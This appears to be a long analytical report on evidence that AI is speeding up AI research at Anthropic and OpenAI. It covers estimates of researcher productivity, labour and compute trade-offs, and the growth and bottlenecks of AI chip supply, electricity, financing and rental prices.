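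Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion, though they are not independent. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low.

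### Who gets the credit

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors had more influence in late 2025, so the 80% does not apply to the whole year. This timing fits Anthropic's estimate, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. METR found that AI still could not independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

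METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This counts against a strict version of the claim that chip supply sets the pace of AI progress. But that claim is about whole industries over many years, and the evidence here covers a single year at Anthropic, which was buying chips quickly throughout.

Training compute is only part of research compute, and the interviews suggest that experiments became more important to Anthropic's staff. One researcher said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another credited Claude with many more experiments being run at the same time. The researcher who felt limited only by ideas and compute added that code was no longer a bottleneck. We would expect this when coding speeds up more than the rest of research, because experiments that are ready to run then have to wait for chips.

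Yet METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, according to Barlark. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration in that period. A researcher may have to wait for chips today even though the company expects enough new chips to keep its research accelerating. The interviews therefore support the modest claim that extra compute is very valuable to a lab at present. METR's forecast is not evidence against the stronger claim that extra labour achieves little if compute is fixed, because nobody expects Anthropic's compute to stay fixed.

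### How much faster researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress without faster growth in training compute, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of the effect. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

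Her first step is to separate better algorithms from larger training runs. If algorithms normally account for a share $s$ of progress and training compute grows at its usual rate, then

$$\text{algorithmic speed-up} = 1 + \frac{\text{overall speed-up} - 1}{s}$$

For overall progress to double, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast if $s$ is two thirds, and three times as fast if $s$ is a half. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because the acceleration might be smaller than METR's estimate and some of it may have other causes.

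Faster algorithmic progress also needs experiments. If labour and compute matter equally and compute follows its usual path, doubling labour multiplies research effort by only $\sqrt{2}$. Labour has to become four times as productive to double the effort, and nine times as productive to triple it. The table applies the same steps to METR's different estimates, with $s$ between a half and two thirds.

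| Overall speed-up | Algorithmic speed-up | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers' models included) | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.7 (80% of Anthropic's increase) | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.3 to 6 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's whole increase) | 2.4 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 3 (a figure that would not surprise METR) | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

The exponent on labour matters just as much. With Greenblatt's value of 0.55, labour would have to become 3.5 to 7.4 times as productive for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. With a value of 0.3, which most of the spending figures imply, it would have to become 10 to 39 times as productive.

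Cotra then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Labs normally offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas by adding staff and chips at a fairly steady rate. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, that difficulty also rises 2.5 times as fast, and the usual growth in staff and chips no longer keeps up.

A rough calculation suggests that ten may even be too low. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort normally grows about threefold a year. To sustain a pace 2.5 times as fast, it would have to grow $3^{2.5}$, or about 16-fold, a year. After four months it would need to be 1.7 times as high as on the usual path, on top of the initial increase. If labour alone made up the difference, it would have to rise by the square of 1.7, or about another threefold. A labour speed-up of about 6 at the start would then have to reach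 about 19. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and it would fall sharply if extra compute supplied part of the increase.

These numbers are relevant to whether extra labour can achieve much with fixed compute. The next table shows the labour needed at different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution, again assuming equal weights and no compute beyond the usual growth.

| σ | Labour needed for 2 times the research effort | For 3 times |
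|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No finite amount is enough | Impossible |
| 0.71 | 5.2 times | 22 times |
| 0.83 | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 9 times |

If AI more than doubled research effort through labour alone, σ cannot be as low as 0.5 with these weights, and the strictest form of the compute objection would be wrong. The other values remain possible, because all of them allow a doubling with a plausible increase in labour. Their effects differ much more as labour grows further. Going from 10 to 100 times the labour would raise research effort another 3.2-fold if σ is 1 but only 1.6-fold if it is 0.71. Cotra warns that naively extrapolating compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation is much less convincing if the gains from labour are already shrinking.

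### What staff and their code suggest

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models now make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to her estimate of ten. Her estimate describes researchers who can think, read and type ten times as fast, not teams with ten times as many people.

The agreement is not strong evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size and the detail and framing of its questions, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. In a 2025 study, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Part of that error came from their inexperience with AI, which would not apply at Anthropic. Redwood Research asked for basic details of a later survey, such as the wording of the question and how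 long people spent on it. Staff estimates also rose from about 4 times in March to 12 times by the autumn, and some of the increase may come from a change in how people think about the question.

Code output offers a different check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, while warning that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with his approach, estimated what it implies for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI does not help with anything else, and each activity adds to output as in a Cobb-Douglas function. Then

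$$\text{researcher speed-up} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

The overall speed-up barely depends on the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work (a different elasticity from the one between labour and compute). At an elasticity of 0.5, the two are strong complements, so researchers spend the time they save on other work, and coding must be 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. At an elasticity of 3, they are close substitutes, so researchers code nearly all day, and coding needs to be only 4.2 times as fast. The overall speed-up is 2.75 times in the first case and 3.07 times in the second.

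Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5, mostly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job, the speed-up falls to about 2, but help with tasks other than coding would raise the estimate. Under Greenblatt's formula, a labour speed-up of 2.8 makes algorithmic progress 1.77 times as fast. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, overall progress is then 1.5 times as fast.

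So in the spring of 2026, researchers were probably working two to three times as fast, well short of the ten times that Cotra infers for the autumn. Anthropic's code output has grown much since then. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports, citing a securities filing, that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Kwa's simple formula gives a speed-up of 6.7 for this figure.

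But at 45 times the code, the answer varies widely with the elasticity between coding and other work, from about 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5 to about 12 at an elasticity of 2. The two code figures also use different base years, and such a steep rise makes it more likely that much of the new code has little value. Code output is therefore consistent with Cotra's estimate, but also with one less than half as large.

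### The chips that faster researchers need

All these estimates of the labour speed-up assume that Anthropic's experiment compute grew no faster than usual. Karthik Tadepalli disputes this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (28 November 2026). He argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for them, and that METR's 80% figure attributes the gains from that extra compute to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute.

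His argument uses Greenblatt's formula, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. If AI doubles the productivity of researchers, each extra chip becomes $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46, times as useful, because there are more good experiments to run on it. If the price of chips stays the same, the lab should keep buying until an extra chip is worth no more than before, which happens when it has twice as many. Research effort has then doubled, and, measured in logarithms, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute. The remaining 20% has other causes.

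If Tadepalli is right, researchers may have sped up much less than Cotra infers. Suppose algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast as before. With Greenblatt's exponents and compute on its usual path, labour must have become 5.3 times as productive. If compute rose in step with labour productivity, labour need only have become 2.5 times as productive, which happens to equal Kwa's estimate for the spring. With that productivity gain but no compute beyond the usual path, algorithms would have improved only 1.7 times as fast, and overall progress would have been 1.4 times its old pace.

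METR and Tadepalli are partly answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, and the full 80% should be attributed to AI. A government could use Tadepalli's split to judge what might happen if it limited research compute while AI assistance continued. He argues that his result supports such a limit.

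The split depends heavily on the price of compute. Barlark, which summarises the post, reports that Tadepalli assumes a constant marginal price and admits that this is probably false. A lab that wants more research chips has to outbid other buyers or take chips from training and customers, and each step may cost more than the last. Suppose that 1% more compute raises the price of the next chip by $e$%. The lab then stops buying sooner, and its best choice gives

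$$\text{AI's share} = 80\% \times \frac{0.55 + e}{1 + e}$$

| Rise in marginal price with each doubling of compute | AI's share of the acceleration | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 36% |
| 25% | 53% | 27% |
| 50% | 57% | 23% |
| 100% | 62% | 18% |
| 150% | 64% | 16% |

Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal price rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. In the formula, that is 80% of what AI and compute contributed together, or 64% of the whole acceleration. AI can account for METR's full 80% only if its help brought no extra compute. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share rises even more slowly, and Tadepalli finds that it stays under 75% even if the price quadruples with each doubling.

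Compute did become more expensive, with H100 rental prices rising 38%. By the same formula, if that rise lasted, a lab whose researchers had become 2.5 times as productive would want only about 1.4 times as many chips, instead of 2.5 times. This estimate is rough because large labs get much of their compute through long contracts at other prices. It also assumes that each further step of progress is worth as much to the company as the last. If progress became more valuable as rivals caught up, Anthropic would have wanted more chips than the formula implies.

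Anthropic's spending is a better test of Tadepalli's split, which requires research compute to have grown well above its earlier trend. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $6.8 billion in 2025, which means spending grew almost exactly fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, it would have reached about $32 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, so the actual figure is only about a quarter above the trend.

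Research's share of the spending also seems to have risen, from about 60% to at least two thirds, which would put spending on research compute at about 1.4 times its trend. Having 1.4 times the compute would make algorithms improve about 16% faster with an exponent of 0.45, or 27% faster with an exponent of 0.7. Either gain is a small part of an acceleration to two or three times the earlier pace, and because of higher prices, the extra money bought less than 1.4 times the compute.

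On these figures, Tadepalli overestimates compute's contribution and underestimates AI's. He would be "shocked" if frontier labs were not constantly reconsidering how they divide their chips, and he calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment. But judging by its total spending, Anthropic may have adjusted by about that little, perhaps because it could not get the chips.

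However, the test has a serious gap because Anthropic may have moved chips from final training runs to experiments, which would not appear in its total spending. Anthropic has proposed that labs publish how they allocate compute, but it cancelled a check that METR had planned on the split between capabilities and safety research. Monthly figures for experiment compute would help settle this dispute more than another estimate of how productive staff feel.

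Tadepalli's argument supports the modest claim about compute, because it implies that chips become more valuable as AI speeds up researchers. It supports the claim that labour achieves little on its own much less strongly. In his model σ is 1, so extra labour never stops helping. If researchers became 2.5 times as productive, the model implies they would improve algorithms 1.7 times as fast with no extra chips.

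### OpenAI's pre-training record

OpenAI's data also show an acceleration, which suggests that it is not only an effect of how Anthropic measures capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI published the history of its pre-training loss, or prediction error, on unseen text from its own code. METR calculated from these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

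Standard scaling laws predict the opposite. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in effective compute cuts the loss that a better model could remove by a constant percentage. With the exponent of 0.089 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the Transformer, the cut is about 19%. If the removable loss starts at 1.00 and effective compute rises tenfold a year, the loss falls by 0.19 in the first year, 0.15 in the second and 0.12 in the third.

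For the loss to fall seven times faster on the same curve, effective compute would have to grow by a factor of at least $10^7$ a year instead of 10. Extra chips cannot explain this, since OpenAI's total compute budget only about tripled in 2026. Either OpenAI found methods that changed the curve itself, or its training data became better suited to this test. A model trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's own, would do better on this test without improving equally at everything else.

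The record is therefore evidence that pre-training can improve faster than the supply of chips grows, at least over months. We can't tell from it whether AI or human researchers found the improvements, or how many experiments they needed. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring many advances in pre-training in quick succession as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics, which suggests that the company expects AI's largest contribution to come later.

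The data also don't show what OpenAI could have done with a fixed number of chips. Its compute grew a lot over the same period, and if some of the new methods work only at large scale, OpenAI may have needed its larger clusters to find them.

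## How fast is the supply of AI chips growing, and what limits it?

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than it did at the start of the boom. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year. In 2023, when labs rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

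### Why the growth figures differ

Published growth rates for AI computing power range from 2.5-fold to about sixfold a year, partly because they cover different periods and measure different things.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold per quarter | 2023 | About 6 times |
| Computing power sold per quarter | 2024 to mid-2026 | 2.5 times |
| Computing power sold per quarter | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3 times |
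| Computing power of all chips sold so far | 2025 | About 3 times |
| Computing power of all chips sold so far | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6 times |
| Capacity of those chips to run AI agents | Year to mid-2026 | 4.6 times |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most of these figures, converts every chip into H100-equivalents based on its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ from these specifications. The database counts chips on delivery, before they are in use, and doesn't subtract chips that are later retired. Retirements hardly matter while sales grow this fast, because at 2.5-fold annual growth the chips sold in the past year make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold.

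Epoch AI presented the 3.3-fold figure as growth in total available capacity, but fitted it to quarterly sales. The figure is therefore an average over a period that includes the 2023 surge. Its 90% confidence interval is 2.7 to 4.1. Sales and total capacity grow at the same rate only if that rate has been steady for some time. When sales growth slows, total capacity grows faster than sales for a while. If sales stayed at today's level, total capacity would still rise by about 90% over the next year and by nearly 50% the year after.

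The 4.6-fold figure is for the same chips as the 2.6-fold figure, but it includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. An AI model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's weights from memory. For an open model with a trillion weights, that is about 500 gigabytes at every step. Memory speed therefore often limits how many agents a chip can run. Newer chips have much faster memory, which adds to the growth, but Epoch AI expects this extra growth to slow. Training depends more on arithmetic, because a chip can process a whole passage of text at once. The 2.6-fold figure is therefore the better guide to how many training experiments the world's chips could run.

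Growth is also uneven from quarter to quarter. According to Epoch AI, shipments of Google's chips doubled to about 2 million H100-equivalents between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly because Google switched to a more powerful chip.

Computing power is growing because companies are spending more and each dollar buys more of it. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together these give $1.7 \times 1.3 \approx 2.2$-fold annual growth, slightly below the observed rate.

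### Making the chip

The three main inputs to an AI chip are processors, packaging and memory, and a shortage of any one limits the number of finished chips. If suppliers can make enough processors for 10 million chips, package 9 million and provide memory for 7 million, only 7 million chips can be finished. The chips then need buildings, electricity and someone to pay for them.

| Stage | Who controls it | State in 2026 | Typical time to add capacity |
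|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | TSMC | Tightening | Two to three years for a new factory |
| Packaging | TSMC | Easier than in 2024, still heavily used | About a year to double output |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Sold out | Two years or more for a new factory |
| Data centres | Cloud companies and developers | Powered sites scarce | About two years for the largest |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | Demand of tens of gigawatts | Often several years for a grid connection |
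| Finance | Cloud companies, credit funds, chip suppliers | Available to leading labs | Months |

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors. It makes them on discs of silicon called wafers, which it then cuts into dies. It finishes each die about 16 weeks before the complete chip ships. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used only about 12% of the world's advanced wafers for AI chips in 2025. Most of the rest went into products such as phones and personal computers. AI companies could therefore get more processors by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for a new factory.

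That reserve is shrinking. Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process, and AI's share of that process rose from 5% in 2025 to 36% in 2026, according to TrendForce figures quoted by Live in the Future. In MarketBeat's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), TSMC says it expects its AI chip business to grow 55% to 60% a year from 2024 to 2029. If AI's use of advanced wafers grew that fast and total output stayed flat, AI chips would use the entire supply in less than five years.

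In January, TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, with 70% to 80% going to advanced processes, and it later settled on the top of that range. Despite this spending, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects shortages to last into 2027 and beyond, according to Mujtaba in *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. A factory begun in 2026 is unlikely to produce many chips before 2028 or 2029.

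In the next step, TSMC mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. This process, called CoWoS, was the main limit on AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four big designers bought nearly all of TSMC's capacity. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly five times as many. Packaging is evidently much quicker to expand than processor production, though it still influences chip design. Live in the Future reports that Nvidia chose two processor dies for its planned Rubin Ultra chip instead of the rumoured four, which would have needed an extremely large package.

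The limit then moved to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) attributes this to American designers' move to chips that need far more memory. The move outweighed the loss of demand from China, a major buyer until new American export controls closed off its market. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200. By the second half of 2025, the four designers were using nearly all the world's supply. Their spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

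By May 2026 all three memory suppliers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to continue through 2027. Big customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines that print the circuits. Buyers rarely offer to equip a supplier's factory when they could get what they need by paying a little more, so this is good evidence that memory was what limited the supply of AI chips.

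AMD's chips compete for the same packaging and memory as Nvidia's, so switching brands does not avoid the shortage. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's most powerful chips. The deal should give Anthropic a larger share of the world's supply without increasing the total much.

### Buildings and electricity

Installing chips in a finished data centre is fairly quick. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that its chips started earning money about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Preparing the site takes much longer. A developer needs permits, electrical equipment, builders and above all a large power connection, so a site that already has power is worth far more than one without. Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack spread 1.43 gigawatts of capacity across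 five sites, most with different developers, to build all five at once.

The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. This is a 3.3-fold increase each year, faster than the growth in total computing power. But the trend is about to pause, and Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, expects it to resume only in late 2027 or early 2028.

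Epoch AI estimates that five companies often called hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

AI data centres worldwide draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A site needs roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling use electricity too.

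More efficient chips partly offset the demand for electricity. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt ran the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips at the start of that period and 900,000 at the end. If chips elsewhere improve at the same rate, electricity use must still grow about 1.9-fold a year for computing power to grow 2.5-fold. But power stations and transmission lines normally take years to build.

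### Who pays for it

The hyperscalers spent $156.1 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that they would spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026) reports that Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, nearly a quarter of the projected total.

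The five hyperscalers have paid for most of the boom out of their own earnings. In June, Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so further growth at this pace depends increasingly on borrowed money.

Anthropic, which owns very few of its chips, is a good test of whether lenders will finance AI computing power. In November 2025 it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure, although its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that others raised for the project, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

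About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money in stages, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money by selling or re-leasing the chips. Broadcom, which helps make these chips and profits from selling more of them, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt, but not on the other $4.5 billion.

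The largest protected portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected portion pays 8.5%. At the higher rate, interest on the $24 billion would cost up to $660 million more a year. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of this difference, because the protected lenders also have first claim on the proceeds if the chips are sold.

A similar arrangement financed the buildings. Five projects borrowed $15.2 billion, which they will repay from Fluidstack's rent, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack defaults. The debt for chips and buildings together comes to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, close to the $50 billion that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said a gigawatt could cost.

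Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be what immediately limits frontier labs. The case supports this for Anthropic, but only 13% of the chip debt was backed solely by Anthropic's credit and the value of the chips, and suppliers such as Broadcom and Google cannot guarantee unlimited amounts. Lending has still continued. Forkast's *Anthropic SPVs Stack $71 Billion in Chip Lease Debt in 60 Days* reports that chip-lease debt linked to Anthropic reached $71 billion within two months.

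The Information has published the opposite view, that capital is now the main bottleneck in building AI infrastructure. The article introduces a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, smaller cloud companies that lack the income of Amazon or Google and have to borrow heavily. Both views may be right, since a lender can be willing to finance Anthropic with Google's support but reluctant to finance a start-up without such a backer.

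The risk of buying too much can also limit orders. A lab has to order chips and buildings before it knows how much computing power its customers will want, and one that orders far too much could go bankrupt. 24/7 Wall St. quotes Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, as saying that small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into "very, very different outcomes" a year or two later. Suppose a lab's revenue could grow anywhere from twofold to tenfold next year. If it orders enough compute for tenfold growth but revenue only doubles, it will have to pay for five times as much capacity as its customers need. A cautious lab will order less than it expects to need and risk a shortage.

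### How one lab can outgrow the world

OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, much faster than the world's total, which was possible because OpenAI began with a small share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of these were running by then if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. The table combines these totals with Epoch AI's later estimates for each lab.

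| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.1 million | 38% | 51% |

The estimates for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because both companies also use their chips for other things, such as choosing which posts and ads people see. Google as a whole owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but roughly half of what it used for machine learning went to its cloud business. Smaller AI developers, companies running open models and scientific users account for some of the remaining chips.

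OpenAI and Anthropic can keep outgrowing the world only until they have taken most of what is available. If their combined share starts at $s_0$, the time until it reaches $s_1$ is

$$t = \frac{\ln(s_1/s_0)}{\ln(g_{\text{labs}}/g_{\text{world}})}$$

where $g$ is the factor by which each grows in a year. Epoch AI's example starts from a 20% share, with the two labs growing fourfold a year and the world threefold. The next table adds the slower world growth of the year to mid-2026.

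| Labs' growth per year | World growth per year | Years until share reaches 40% | Years until share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4 times | 2.6 times | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 4.8 | 9.7 |

On the middle row, the two companies would have 80% of the world's AI computing power by early 2029. They would probably reach their limit sooner, since Google and Meta own about a third of the total and want much of it for themselves. OpenAI's own plans imply slower growth. It expects its power capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its capacity growth will have slowed from threefold to 2.5-fold a year. Better chips would make its computing power grow faster than its power capacity.

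So far, computing power is concentrating at least as quickly as forecasters expected. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicted that the two or three largest AI companies would each have 15–20% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027, up from 5–10%. If chips are installed slowly, OpenAI already had close to 15% at the end of 2025.

Once the leading labs can no longer increase their share of the industry's computing power, theirs can grow fourfold a year only if the whole industry's does. With chips becoming 30% more cost-effective a year, spending would have to triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $9 trillion in 2029, more than a quarter of the current American economy. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate the economy dramatically.

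### How short is the supply?

The most quoted evidence of a shortage is that demand for AI output seems to be growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it is growing 3.4-fold. The comparison comes from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which estimated how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generate if all those sold by the end of 2025 ran one large open model. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The number of tokens they could generate depends heavily on how much text the model must process before it answers.

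| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Typical use | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | Coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | Long agent sessions | 500 million |

All AI providers together were processing about 5 billion tokens a second. Most were probably input, and at eight input tokens for each output token, about 600 million a second were output. The Blackwell chips could have handled that easily if the requests were short. But if all software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they might want 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, and the chips would have difficulty meeting that demand at the longest inputs. The estimate also overstates supply, because it assumes that every chip serves customers and none is used for research.

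The growth rates are weaker evidence of a shortage than they appear. The tenfold figure comes mostly from counts of tokens that companies processed, so supply did keep up with that demand, through better software and smaller models as well as more chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not know the size of the models that processed these tokens. Its later estimate of 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity would also narrow the gap, with demand outgrowing supply by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9.

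Rental prices are more convincing evidence. A chip normally loses value as better ones appear. If new chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the rent on an H100 should fall by about 10% in five months. Instead, the rent rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, which left it 54% above that trend. By May, prices for AI chips in general had risen by about 30% since the start of the year.

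Rivals are also renting chips from one another. Anthropic is renting all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The deal is worth up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. If that price covered only Colossus 1, it would be about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent. The Colossus 2 capacity makes the real figure lower, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, even though it owns more AI chips than any other company.

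In November 2025 a Google executive told staff that the company had to double its AI capacity every six months to meet demand, according to OODA Loop's *Google must double AI compute every 6 months to meet demand*. That is fourfold growth a year. If Google started with a quarter of the world's AI chip supply and relied on adding chips alone to grow at that rate, it would need more than the world's entire supply in just over three years.

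Companies have also rationed computing power among their customers. Anthropic has reduced usage limits at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. It has made a smaller model the default for some users, and ChatGPT automatically sends easy questions to cheaper models, according to Heim's interview with Scientific American.

In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans doubts that the shortage will last. He attributes the shortage of early 2026 to sudden demand from software development, and notes that a trillion dollars or more of new data centres are on the way. He may be right that prices will fall once they open. But memory suppliers expect shortages through 2027, so any earlier relief would have to come mostly from more efficient software or weaker demand.

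Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, describes a scenario in which compute instead becomes much more expensive. He notes that Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold in a year, while a lab's compute typically grows threefold. If both trends continued, revenue per unit of compute would more than triple every year, and labs could afford to bid up its price. Patel sees no deep reason why the revenue trend must continue.

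### What a shortage leaves for research

Using chips for research costs a lab more when customers want more computing power than it can supply. Renting 10,000 H100s for a ten-day experiment would have cost about $4.1 million at October 2025 prices and $5.6 million at March 2026 prices. For a lab that is turning customers away, the real cost is the revenue those chips could have earned, which may be higher.

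Research compute can stop growing even in a lab that is expanding fast. Suppose a lab has a million chips, half for customers and half for research, and quadruples its fleet in a year. If customers' needs grow fivefold, serving them takes 2.5 million chips, leaving research with 1.5 million, three times as many as before. If their needs grow sevenfold, serving them takes 3.5 million, and research has the same 500,000 it started with.

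OpenAI has been closer to the first case. Its spending on compute rose 2.4-fold, from about $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16 billion in 2025, while its spending on research compute was on track to rise only 1.8-fold. Research's share of compute spending fell from about three quarters to little more than half. At Anthropic, by contrast, research seems to have kept or increased its share in 2026 despite extraordinary customer demand. A shortage therefore doesn't always reduce research's share, because a lab can ration its customers instead.

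New chips may ease the conflict between serving customers and running training experiments, because their capacity to run agents and answer customers has grown faster than their arithmetic speed. A lab that moves its customers onto chips with faster memory can serve them with a smaller share of its computing power and leave more for experiments, unless cheaper agents attract enough extra demand to fill the chips.

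High demand also gives labs money to outbid others, but as long as memory limits the number of chips, each chip one lab buys leaves one fewer for everyone else. Universities and start-ups that rent chips by the month will probably lose out first, because they have neither long contracts at old prices nor a supplier willing to guarantee their debts.

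## What would faster or slower compute growth do to AI progress?

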